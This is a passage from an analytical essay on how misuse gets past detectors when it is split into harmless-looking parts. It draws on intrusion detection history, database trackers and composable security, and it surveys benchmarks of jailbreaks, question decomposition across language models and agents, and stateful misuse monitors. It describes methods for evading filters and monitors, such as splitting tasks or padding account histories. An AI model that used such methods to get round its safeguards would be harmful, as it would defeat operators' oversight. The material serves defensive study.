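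Analysts have the same limit, so the daily figure is useful for deciding how many people to hire. But that figure applies only to networks with similar traffic, and the simulated base had little. McHugh measured average traffic of 9 to 51 kilobits per second on four of the training days, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. A buyer who expected 10 false alarms a day from the published results could have ended up with hundreds.

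### Attacks spread over several sessions

The unit also affects which attacks a detector can catch, as researchers at the University of California, Davis, found before the DARPA evaluations. *A methodology for testing intrusion detection systems* (Puketza, Zhang and colleagues, 1996) used scripts that imitated users to test the Network Security Monitor, an early detector built at Davis. In a 1997 paper, the group split attacks that normally run in sequence into several simultaneous or overlapping sessions, and the monitor gave some of the split attacks lower scores. According to McHugh's summary, the researchers noted that the monitor evaluated each connection independently, which might let an intruder hide an attack by splitting it.

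The Network Security Monitor searched traffic for suspicious keywords. Suppose a simplified version gives a connection one point for each keyword and raises an alarm at three points. An intruder who uses four keywords in one connection sets off the alarm. If the intruder splits them evenly between two connections, each scores two and there is no alarm. The designer could add up the points for all connections to the same computer within an hour. That would catch the intruder, but it would also raise an alarm whenever three honest users each used one keyword.

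Lincoln Laboratory included some split attacks in its tests. In one, the intruder logs in as an ordinary user, schedules the break-in to run after the session ends, and logs in again later to collect the results. Neither login looks unusual. To trace the break-in to its source, a detector would have to connect it with a session that might have ended weeks earlier.

The scoring gave researchers little reason to build a detector that could recognize how the connections in a break-in fitted together. When a break-in covered several connections, the lab counted it as one attack and used the highest score the detector had given to any of them. A detector could therefore get full credit for flagging one connection without linking it to the others. McHugh added that the rules seemed to prevent a detector from relabeling earlier sessions once the last one had revealed the attack.

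In 1998 the stealthy attacks, including the split ones, were barely harder to detect than the others. Kendall explains that the training data contained examples of them, and that every user-to-superuser attack still opened the command window that gave it away. In 1999 the lab made the stealthy attacks harder to detect, partly by removing that clue. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that detectors watching network traffic then missed many of them.

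But three detectors that used the internal logs of a computer running the Solaris operating system caught all 11 user-to-superuser attacks on it, including six stealthy ones. This kind of attack ends with an ordinary user taking full control, whatever the intruder does beforehand, and the logs can show that moment. A defender who can observe the harmful step may not need to link the steps before it.

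Slow scans have no such moment. An intruder could check one entry point a day for 100 days, or split the scan among several computers. Kendall wrote that detectors didn't keep enough information to notice this, and that keeping it was "simply not practical" given the amount of traffic on a typical network. The 1998 evaluation included no scans that were both very slow and spread over several sources. In 1999 the lab ran 11 stealthy versions of one kind of scan, and the best system found three. The rules in many detectors reacted only to faster scans. People on both sides of the evaluation understood this threat, so the difficulty of storing and searching the data explains the weak defenses better than a missing category.

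### From the recordings to KDD Cup 1999

The recordings stayed in use long after the evaluations ended. By the time the lab reported its 1999 results, more than 90 sites had downloaded some or all of the 1998 data. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann report in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* that the total for both years soon passed 160. Developers used the data for commercial products as well as research, and some organizations used it to train security analysts.

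A data mining conference also turned part of the 1998 recordings into a contest, KDD Cup 1999, which attracted 24 participants. The contest data was a table in which each row described one connection and was labeled as normal or as a particular type of attack. The attack types belonged to the same four categories. Some columns counted other recent connections, for instance to the same computer in the previous two seconds, which helped programs recognize fast scans. But the rows had no dates or network addresses, so nobody could use them to reconstruct an attack that lasted several days. Anyone who trained a program on this table was training it to judge individual connections, whether or not they had considered other units.

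Researchers kept using the DARPA recordings and the KDD Cup table for many years. In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that both were too old for any current study. They were more concerned that detectors based on machine learning were common in research but rare in practice. They blamed the serious consequences of errors, the variety of normal traffic and the lack of good public data, among other things. Relabeling the old attacks would not solve any of these problems.

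### Linking alerts

Haines and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluations had mostly tested "atomic" attacks, meaning single actions. By then, other researchers were developing programs that combine alerts from several detectors to recognize a larger operation. The lab made two new recordings for them, each containing one complete operation. In the first, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker contacts every address at the base to find out which computers are running.
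2. The attacker checks those computers for a service with a known flaw.
3. The attacker uses the flaw to break into three of them.
4. The attacker installs software on all three that can flood a target with traffic.
5. The attacker orders the three computers to flood another military site.

Detectors might raise a separate alert for each step. A program that linked the alerts could show the analyst one operation in progress, perhaps in time to stop the flood.

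Progress was slow, and in 2003 Mell and colleagues wrote that detection systems still had "only limited capabilities" for linking events. Linking events also requires some of the steps to set off an alert. That was likely here, because the lab had chosen to script an unskilled attacker who made little effort to hide.

The order of events is evidence against a strong version of the steering claim. Researchers were already working on linked alerts before the lab made data for testing them, and the lab made that data in response to the researchers' needs. A benchmark built around single actions may have slowed this work but didn't prevent it.

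### Categories and convenience

The influence of the four categories is hard to separate from the appeal of free data, because researchers got both in the same download. The data would have been attractive under any labels. Lippmann and colleagues needed between a week and a month to prepare each type of attack, and few outside groups could have built an imitation Air Force base. A student with a new detection method could instead download the recordings and compare results with other people's.

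Tests that didn't rely on Lincoln Laboratory's data also suggest that convenience influences which attacks evaluators choose. Mell and colleagues reviewed evaluations by magazines, testing companies and other laboratories, and found that many relied heavily on scans, which they attributed to scanning tools being easy to get. This is what one would expect if availability counted for more than the taxonomy.

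The clearest change in research priorities came from the division between old and new attacks rather than from the four categories. In 1998 the best systems caught about 80% of the denial-of-service and remote-to-user attacks that had appeared in the training data, but fewer than 25% of the new ones. Lippmann and colleagues report that these results turned research toward methods for detecting new attacks. In 1999 the average detection rates were 72% for old attacks carried out openly and 19% for new ones. This supports the premise that measured results attract research, and it shows that the way a benchmark divides its test cases can influence a funder.

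Comparing the two years' results can't isolate the effect of scoring by session, because the lab changed other parts of the test at the same time. In 1999 it kept the original categories, added a fifth for theft of protected files, and stopped scoring by session. A detector then only had to report the time of an attack, the computer attacked and a confidence level. If the session rule had been holding back work on split attacks, detection of those attacks should have improved. But the lab also introduced Windows computers, attacks from inside the base and better-hidden versions of old attacks, which could have changed detection rates too.

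Researchers could run a cleaner test with the original recordings, which still contain the dates and addresses missing from the KDD Cup table. They could give one group of teams the data with a label on every connection, and another group the same data with one label for each complete attack. If the second group built more detectors that remember earlier sessions, the labels would be the likely cause, because both groups would have had equal access to the same traffic.

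## Harm that appears only when harmless parts are combined

A break-in split across several logins usually still ends in an act that a detector could recognize, such as an ordinary user taking full control of a computer, but some misuse of language models includes no such act. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a threat report about people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. At each stage of recruitment, these applicants used language models for help that honest applicants also ask for, such as writing cover letters and answering interview questions.

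Harm is compositional when each answer in a set is acceptable alone but the set as a whole is not. Formally, let h(S) be the harm that a set of answers S makes possible, and let t be the most harm an operator will accept. The harm is compositional when h({x}) ≤ t for every answer x in S, but h(S) > t.

Sometimes small harms add up. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* gives the example of satellite photos: a government might be willing to release any one of them, but the whole collection would reveal what its satellites can do and which places it has been watching. In other cases the items complement each other, as the fragments of code do in return-oriented programming. Each item may be useless without the rest, so a defender who scored each one for harm and added up the scores could get zero.

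Who could notice the combination depends on how the attacker spreads the requests.

| Where the requests are | Who has a record of all of them |
|---|---|
| One conversation | The provider, in a single transcript |
| Several sessions of one account | The provider, if it stores the sessions and links them |
| Several accounts | The provider, but it may not know that the accounts belong together |
| Several models or providers | Possibly only the attacker |

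Even when compositional misuse happens within one conversation, it differs from multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo because it never involves the model giving a forbidden answer that an output filter could catch.

### The database tracker

Statisticians faced this problem in the 1970s. A statistical database lets users ask about groups, such as the total salary of all mathematicians, but is supposed to keep each person's record private. Many designers believed it was enough to refuse questions about very small groups.

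Suppose a database covers 20 people and answers only questions about groups of 3 to 17. The upper limit is there because anyone who could get the total for all 20 people and for 19 of them could subtract one from the other. An attacker wants the salary of the only woman among six mathematicians. The database refuses a question about her alone, so the attacker asks two permitted questions (amounts in thousands of dollars):

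- The six mathematicians earn 420 in total.
- The five men among them earn 340 in total.

The woman therefore earns 420 − 340 = 80.

*The Tracker* (1979) gives the example of a database of 12 university employees that only answers questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. The five women earn $90,000 in total, and the four who aren't computer science professors earn $75,000, so the remaining woman, a computer science professor, earns $15,000. Denning, Denning and Schwartz called the formula that selects those four women a tracker.

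That method needs a new tracker for each victim. Denning and colleagues showed that a single "general tracker" can work for everyone. If the database refuses groups smaller than k or larger than n − k, where n is the number of records, any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members will do. To find the total for a small group C, the attacker uses this formula:

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(everyone)

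Together, the first two totals on the right count the members of C twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. In the 20-person database, k is 3, so the six mathematicians can serve as T. Suppose the other 14 people, including a dean, earn 900 in total. The dean and the mathematicians earn 530, and the dean and the non-mathematicians earn 900 because the dean is already one of the 14. The attacker can't ask for the total for everyone because the group is too large, but can add the mathematicians' 420 to the others' 900 to get 1,320. The dean therefore earns 530 + 900 − 1,320 = 110.

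Stricter limits don't help much. A general tracker can exist as long as k is no more than a quarter of n, and a method with two trackers works up to a third. In a database of 20 people, the two-tracker method could still work even if the database answered only questions about 6 to 14 of them. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits would make a database useless for statistics and still not secure the records. They also proved that a general tracker must exist if n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable groups, so variety in a population makes its records easier to attack.

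The size rule failed because it checked each question separately, and the difference between two answers revealed the secret. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) similarly criticized the access controls of the time for having "no notion of a history of information already given out". Keeping a history would help against a careless attacker who asked both questions, but a second user could ask the second one.

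### A budget for privacy

Denning and colleagues saw that a database can't give exact answers about arbitrary groups and also keep every record completely secret. One way out is to make the answers slightly wrong. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and others introduced in 2006, made this idea precise. A program M that adds random noise to its answers satisfies it at level ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of possible outputs S,

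Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

If ε is 0.1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 1.105 times as likely, so anyone who reads the result learns very little about whether that record was included or what it contained.

The composition rule covers repeated questions. If a database answers k questions with privacy losses ε₁ to ε_k, using fresh noise each time, the total loss is at most

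ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

This follows from the definition, because the probabilities of independent noise multiply, and multiplying e^ε₁ by e^ε₂ gives e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The operator can therefore set a total budget and stop answering when it runs out. With a budget of 1, the database could answer ten questions that each use 0.1, or two that each use 0.5. An attacker can't remove the noise by asking the same question a thousand times and averaging the answers, because every repeat uses some of the budget.

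Suppose none of the mathematicians earns more than $200,000, so one record can change a total by at most $200,000. With a standard kind of noise, the answer to a question that uses 0.5 units of the privacy budget is wrong by $200,000 / 0.5 = $400,000 on average. Subtracting one such answer from another reveals almost nothing about a salary of $80,000. The noise also makes totals useless for a group of six, but in a database of a million people, an error of $400,000 in the total changes the average salary by only 40 cents.

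The privacy budget applies to the data rather than to each user, so an attacker can't get more answers by opening more accounts. But an attacker can still combine answers from two organizations that hold data on the same people. The privacy losses add up, and neither organization tracks the total.

According to *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), researchers proposed differential privacy to address attacks that combine pieces of data. This is a fairly good example of a named problem leading to a defense, though the defense came 27 years after the tracker paper. That paper cites work on random rounding from 1972, so noise was already a known defense. Researchers still lacked a measure of privacy loss that they could add up across questions, and naming the threat gave them a reason to look for one.

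### Secure systems that leak when joined

Engineers who built military computers met the same problem when they connected them. Anderson's chapter describes a device with two secret inputs, H₁ and H₂. It combines them with a random bit R and releases the result publicly:

L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R

The device computes L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R, where R is a random bit and ⊕ gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. It also sends R out on a secret channel. An outsider who sees only L learns nothing, because R is random. But if someone connects the secret output to the second input, H₂ becomes R, the two copies of R cancel out, and L equals the secret H₁.

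Daryl McCullough found a subtler case, which *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) analyzes. It involves generalized noninterference, which requires, roughly, that nothing an outsider observes can rule out any secret input.

In McCullough's example, two systems process secret messages. If a system has finished all its messages when it receives a cancel command, it may publicly report "nothing to cancel", but doesn't have to. McLean supposes that a finished system makes this report half the time, and that each system works so fast that it has always finished when the command arrives. Under these assumptions, neither system leaks anything by itself.

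Now an engineer connects them so that each passes its secret messages to the other. Any secret message then circulates between them, so one of the two is always busy. Both systems report "nothing to cancel" 25% of the time when there is no secret message, but never when there is one. An outsider who sees both reports therefore knows that no message was circulating, and a malicious program with access to secrets could send or withhold messages as a code. McLean calculates that each signal carries about a sixth of a bit.

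McLean proved that generalized noninterference still holds when one system only passes its output to the next, so feedback is the cause. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) also proved that noninterference holds when systems are combined without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it with feedback. Other properties hold under feedback without special treatment. McCullough (1990) proposed one called restrictiveness in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, and McLean proposed a simpler one called separability, which works only if public activity can't affect secret activity.

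Engineers could also break a policy without any feedback. Under the rules that followed the Orange Book, a system rated B3 could generally handle unclassified to secret data, or confidential to top secret data, but no system could handle both unclassified and top secret data. Connecting an approved B3 system of each kind at the secret level created a path between unclassified and top secret data.

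Here too, describing the problem led researchers to look for solutions, and they found some within a few years. The effect on products is harder to see. Anderson writes that feedback is "pervasive" in real life and that composition remains hard even for ideal components. The Defense Department's large research program on such systems has ended, and most government systems now operate at a single level of secrecy. Cheaper hardware helped make that possible by letting agencies buy a separate computer for each level.

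### Leakage through permitted answers

In a 2023 paper, Glukhov and four colleagues applied this idea to language models, arguing that censoring a model's answers can't guarantee safety because an attacker can assemble a forbidden result from permitted answers. The 2024 paper turned the argument into a measurement and a bound.

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" tries to make a model produce a forbidden output, as in a jailbreak, while an "inferential adversary" tries to learn something forbidden, whatever the outputs look like. An evaluator can tell whether a security adversary succeeded by checking whether any single answer was forbidden, but has to compare what an inferential adversary believed before and after the whole exchange.

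Their measure uses the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question, which is p₀ before the exchange and p₁ after it:

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

An attacker who goes from 10% to 90% confidence has gained much more than one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both have become nine times as confident. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

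In one test, a small model answered multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry before and after consulting a larger model protected by Llama Guard. Asking the larger model related questions that it was willing to answer leaked more information on average than a common jailbreak method, and set off the filter less often. The difference was statistically significant in three of four comparisons.

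The bound resembles the one for differential privacy. If a defense limits the expected leakage from any one answer to ε, the leakage from k answers is at most

kε + a term for dependence between the answers

The extra term is zero if each answer depends only on the forbidden fact and independent noise. It can be large when the answers complement each other, as the two salary totals do. The formula also treats the questions as fixed in advance, but an attacker can read one answer before choosing the next question.

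A model can meet the per-answer limit by randomly returning a blank instead of its real answer. If the worst possible answer would leak 0.2 and the limit is 0.01, the model can give its real answer at most 5% of the time (0.01 / 0.2). Honest users would also get blanks 95% of the time on any question the rule covers. Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general bound on how useful the model can be to users who want to learn something close to the forbidden fact.

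Noise can hide a secret in a database without spoiling the statistics, because a statistician wants to know about a million people and the secret concerns only one of them. The comparison with databases fails for chatbots because a biology student and someone planning an attack may want the same fact. The defense also requires the operator to know how much the worst answer could tell any attacker, which nobody can calculate for a real chatbot. The paper is therefore more useful for showing what an operator would have to give up for a guarantee than as a design for a product.

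The problem also affects private data. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its instructions or stored memories, its harmless answers carry some information about the secret. The researchers trained an attacker that extracted full Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They suggest that a defense may need mathematical limits on leakage, as databases did.

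### Combining safe models

A model can be safe because it refuses harmful requests or because it isn't capable enough to fulfill them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, pointed out that an attacker can combine one of each. Many harmful projects include both difficult, harmless parts and easy, harmful ones. A capable model will do the difficult parts, and a weaker one that rarely refuses can do the rest.

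In the largest test by Jones and colleagues, the goal was to produce computer code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model with open weights, succeeded alone in at most 3.3% of cases. Together they succeeded in 43%. The researchers also split the task but had a single model do both parts. This usually made little difference, so most of the gain came from using two models with different strengths.

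This pair showed the largest effect. Mistral 7B, another weak model, already succeeded 24% of the time alone, and that rose to 50% with Claude 3 Opus. A language model, GPT-4, judged the results, and all the models are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. A developer who tests a model only in isolation won't find this risk, and the risk can grow after release whenever someone publishes a new model to combine it with.

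The defender is also in a worse position than a database operator, because the company behind the capable model has records of only the harmless requests. If the attacker runs the weaker model on a private computer, no company has a record of the harmful part.

### When attackers and ordinary users ask the same thing

Brown and colleagues write of "the impossibility of misuse detection at the level of individual prompts". The argument for this has four premises:

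1. Attackers send requests that ordinary users also send.
2. Answers to those requests are enough to help the attacker do serious harm.
3. The defense decides from the text of one request.
4. The operator wants to keep answering ordinary users.

If all four conditions hold, the defense must fail. A filter that refuses a given request 30% of the time will refuse 30% of the attackers who send it and 30% of everyone else who sends it. Better training can't change this, because the filter has no information that distinguishes the two groups.

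The second premise is true of some projects. Jones and colleagues' experiment supports it for flawed code, as long as the attacker has a second model. The third can be false even for a defense with no memory, since a company could answer some questions only for approved users, such as laboratories whose identity it has checked. Whether the fourth is true depends on the request. Refusing to write cover letters would annoy millions of people, while refusing an obscure question about a pathogen might affect a few dozen.

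Only the first premise can be tested with Brown and colleagues' own data. They took questions that leading models refuse and questions that the models answer, and divided both sets into smaller, harmless-looking questions. If the smaller questions from the two sets were indistinguishable, a detector would do no better than chance at telling which set each came from.

The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.60, and 0.76 after the researchers trained it on examples of the same attack. For jailbreaks, it scored 0.71 before training and 0.89 after. The smaller questions were therefore hard to tell apart but not identical, so "impossibility" is too strong a word for this case.

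The test may make detection look easier or harder than it is. The safe questions didn't come from real users, most of whom ask about subjects far from biological weapons. The trained detector also had an advantage because its training examples came from the same model that wrote the attacks.

An AUC of 0.76 is also too low to filter single requests reliably. If the scores for harmful and safe requests follow bell curves of the same width, a filter that blocks 1% of safe requests will catch only about 9% of harmful ones. Averaging scores across an account can work much better. If an attacker sends 12 harmful requests from one account and the errors in their scores are unrelated, a defense that averages the 12 scores could catch about 87% of such attackers while blocking 1% of ordinary users. An attacker can bring the average closer to an ordinary user's by adding harmless requests, or can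 divide the 12 requests among 12 accounts, each of which then has only about a 9% chance of being caught.

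## Whether multi-turn and combined misuse have been neglected

Most of the best-known safety benchmarks for language models score one answer to one prompt. They don't cover someone who builds up to a harmful request over a conversation, or who splits a harmful project among several conversations. Researchers had described both methods by 2024, so the shortage of tests may reflect neglect. But such tests are hard to build, and while simpler attacks still worked, attackers had little need for more elaborate ones.

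### An audit of attacks and benchmarks

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, compared published attacks on language models with the benchmarks available for testing them. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers dating from 2023 to early 2026. They then merged different names for the same attack (one attack had 29), which left 2,521 groups.

The researchers sorted the attacks into a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's possible targets, adapted from STRIDE, and its six columns are the kinds of defense an attack gets around. For example, an attack that hides a harmful request in a cipher goes in the column for input filters. They then checked which of the 24 cells had a benchmark.

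| Attacker's target | Cells with a benchmark | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 4 of 6 | HarmBench |
| Control of the system or its tools | 1 of 6 | InjecAgent, AgentDojo |
| Private information | 1 of 6 | InjecAgent, AgentDojo |
| Disruption of the service | 0 of 6 | None |

Benchmarks covered at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%), and three more benchmarks that the researchers checked covered no additional cells. This figure may exaggerate the gap, because the six covered cells contain about 80% of the attack types in the researchers' taxonomy and five of the 24 cells contain none. One of those five empty cells, for attacks that steal information through instructions hidden in outside data, is nevertheless among the six with a benchmark. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test such attacks, so these attacks were probably sorted into other cells.

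The audit has other limits. In a manual check of 13 papers, the language model had missed about 11% of the attacks. The audit's papers came from a database that doesn't publish its selection rules. The database lacked 18 of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in another survey, although it had other papers on the same techniques. Companies may also have private tests that fill some of the cells.

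The grid can't show whether researchers have neglected misuse spread over many requests, because neither axis records how many requests or accounts an attack needs. Iyer and colleagues classify multi-turn attacks as deception or psychological manipulation, which puts them in the persuasion column. HarmBench gets full credit in that column for five methods of writing a persuasive prompt. A reader of the grid would conclude that HarmBench covers multi-turn attacks, although each of the five methods produces a single prompt.

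Compositional misuse fits the grid even less well. Each of the six columns stands for a defense that would stop every attack in that column if it worked perfectly, such as a model that could decode any disguised message. Even working perfectly, none of them would stop someone who openly asks permitted questions and combines the answers in private.

### Single prompts and conversations

Partial lists suggest that most standard benchmarks use single prompts. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 that judge a model's answer to a prompt or scenario, including HarmBench and AILuminate, and calls this group the most mature. It lists only five text-based benchmarks for longer interactions, and these mostly cover conversation skills, persuasion, deception and social behavior rather than misuse. *SafeMT* (2025) includes a table of seven earlier safety benchmarks, of which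 four use single prompts and three use conversations.

The oldest of the seven benchmarks in that table is a collection of nearly 39,000 test conversations from 2022. So researchers had thought of testing conversations before single prompts became the standard.

Testing models in conversations provides information that single-prompt tests don't. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scored the same models in both formats. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but the model that came sixth on single prompts came first in conversations, and the one that came third fell to eighth. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared the two formats using the same harmful aims and found that attacks succeeded more often in conversations, and that their success rate rose with the number of turns.

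Bisconti and colleagues tested nine models as office assistants that could read and edit files. In each of 157 scenarios, a simulated employee asked for ordinary edits, and most scenarios later included a risky request. The assistant failed if it left a file in an unsafe state, regardless of what it told the employee. The models failed 44.4% of the time overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. They refused harmless work in only five of 1,020 control cases. The 44.4% doesn't show how much starting with ordinary requests contributed, because researchers would have to compare it with the failure rate when the risky request comes first.

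*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports a multi-turn test of ten leading models on 100 harmful behaviors. For 79 of the behaviors, the attack succeeded against at least eight models. But the most effective first-turn strategies succeeded on that turn between 54% and 72% of the time, so many of these attacks didn't need more than one turn.

Two other tests had similar results. *ADVERSA* (2026) was a small test with five conversations per model. Every success against Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came in the first round, and only one conversation in the whole test succeeded because the attacker changed approach after a refusal. In *PsychJail* (2026), which allowed five turns, the median success came on the first turn for all four models, partly because the researchers had trained their attacking program to succeed early.

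A multi-turn attacker also gets more attempts. If a single prompt works 20% of the time and earlier messages have no effect on later ones, at least one of five tries will work 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). *MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly points out that a method may have a higher success rate because its prompts are better or just because it searched longer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, declines to compare published multi-turn success rates because the studies use different turn limits, judges and model versions.

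These tests show that many current models are still easy to misuse, but not how much of the danger comes from the conversation itself.

### Splitting questions that models refuse

Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) to study attackers who split a harmful question into separate requests.

They started with existing questions about hazardous biology and had GPT-4.1 write more dangerous versions. They kept a question only if it met three conditions:

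- Three capable models that rarely refuse gave the same answer, which the researchers took to be correct.
- Safety-trained Claude models refused to answer it, since an attacker wouldn't bother to split a question that a model answers directly.
- Two weaker models usually got it wrong, since an attacker could otherwise use those models alone.

The researchers kept 50 multiple-choice questions, about 1% of those generated. As in Jones and colleagues' experiment, a weak model divided each question into harmless-looking parts, a strong model answered the parts, and the weak model used those answers to choose a final one. The researchers compared this method with four ordinary jailbreaks, including Crescendo, a multi-turn attack. Every method could call the strong model 12 times per question.

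The table shows how often the attacker got the correct answer. The last column is for the researchers' improved version of splitting.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
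| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Guessing among four choices would score about 25%, and the weak model scored roughly 28% to 33% when it answered all the parts itself. Splitting therefore helped the attacker with every strong model, but it clearly beat the best jailbreak only on GPT-5 and o3. It had a small lead on GPT-4o, and an ordinary jailbreak did as well or better on the other four models.

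GPT-5 resisted ordinary jailbreaks far better than any other model in the table, and splitting the questions made the most difference with it. But o3-mini answered most of the questions when asked directly, so an attacker had little reason to split them. If this pattern holds, split misuse will become relatively more important as companies get better at stopping other kinds of misuse.

Splitting adds the most danger when the most capable protected models are well ahead of the ones an attacker can download. The weak model in the table, Qwen2.5-7B, is small. When the researchers replaced it with Qwen3-235B, a much larger downloadable model, it answered 73% of the questions both alone and with help from GPT-5. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with that help, but part of its low starting score came from refusals, which an attacker could probably remove by retraining it.

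Fifty questions is a small set, and multiple-choice answers are only a rough measure of practical help. The gains were also smaller on a second set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because models refused fewer of them to begin with.

### Splitting tasks for agents

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested agents that could use databases, file storage and messaging systems. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories. Almost half of the tasks involve falsifying audit records or financial crime.

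The researchers first gave each agent the whole task in one prompt. They then gave it the same task in parts, six on average, erasing its memory after each part but keeping its changes to files and databases. Six agents, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, behaved similarly. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused much less from the start.

| Outcome | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused (six agents) | 88.3% to 96.4% | 5.5% to 16.6% |
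| Completed (six agents) | 2.8% or less | 42.7% to 68.3% |
| Refused (Qwen3-Coder-30B) | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Completed (Qwen3-Coder-30B) | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counted as refused if the agent refused even one part. Agents that failed to finish a split task usually made a mistake rather than refusing. GPT-5.6-sol completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers attribute this to overthinking.

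Separate safety filters didn't help much either. Three of them, including Llama Guard 4, labeled about 97% of the parts harmless.

Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks to divide cleanly into harmless parts, so the results don't show how many harmful projects an attacker could split this way. An earlier benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, spread existing harmful tasks over several turns, and refusal rates fell from 20–55% to 7–24%. The remaining refusals suggest that tasks not designed for splitting are more likely to show signs of their purpose.

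The agents also did every part of a task in one shared workspace. Whoever runs that workspace could check for dangerous changes to its files and databases without linking the requests, much as some of the 1999 intrusion detectors caught stealthy break-ins by watching for the final step. This wouldn't work against an attacker who only collects answers.

### Documented cases

Real cases show that misuse over several requests happens, but they don't show how often. Brown and colleagues begin with an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 that left one person dead and seven injured. The person responsible had asked ChatGPT several separate questions while preparing. This is weak evidence of deliberate evasion, because people normally ask about different parts of a project one at a time. A filter that checks each prompt separately can miss such a person even if they aren't trying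 to hide anything.

Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign is better evidence. Attackers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and split their intrusions into many requests that each looked plausible alone. Anthropic responded partly by finding and banning the accounts involved. As Brown and colleagues note, the report doesn't specify how the work was spread among accounts, so it can't show whether Anthropic had to link several accounts to detect the attackers.

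Companies can report only the cases they discover, so their reports miss anyone who split a harmful project into parts and avoided detection. Outside researchers can't fill this gap. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* that they can't estimate how common these attacks are because they don't have access to private usage logs.

The potential harm may be growing, though. Liao and colleagues split 600 harmful aims into questions and varied only the model that answered them. Within two model families, the larger models' combined answers tended to be more useful for the harmful aim. Language models rated the usefulness, so human experts might disagree.

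### How a defense adds up evidence

A stateful defense combines evidence that is weak in each request but strong in total. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 is malicious, and malicious accounts send a certain kind of request twice as often as others. One such request raises the chance that an account is malicious to only about 2 in 10,000. But if each request provides independent evidence, 14 of them multiply the odds by 2^14, or 16,384, which raises the probability to about 62%.

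Real defenses rarely have exact probabilities like these. A sequential monitor is usually a language model that reads the conversation so far, gives it a suspicion score after each new message, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 versions of misuse monitors on about 6,200 agent transcripts. The versions that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

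A monitor also needs to raise its alarm at the right time. In one transcript, the agent first commits to a harmful step at message 25 and completes the attacker's goal at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that still looks legitimate, while one at message 71 would come after the damage. Pramod and colleagues therefore scored whether the first alarm came between the first and last harmful steps. All the monitors did poorly on split tasks, even though the typical interval was ten messages long, compared with two for prompt injection.

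Performance also varies greatly between studies. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses, a reconstructed sequential monitor caught about 12% of successful attacks and flagged 15% of harmless conversations.

These monitors read one conversation at a time. To cover several conversations, Brown and colleagues first tried giving a detector each user's most recent prompts. Attackers could defeat this by sending enough harmless requests to push the suspicious ones out of that window. The researchers then kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old they were, and had a model judge them together.

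Judging a user's history instead of single prompts raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a version of Llama Guard trained on similar attacks, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general model. The stronger model was apparently better at detecting how the prompts fitted together.

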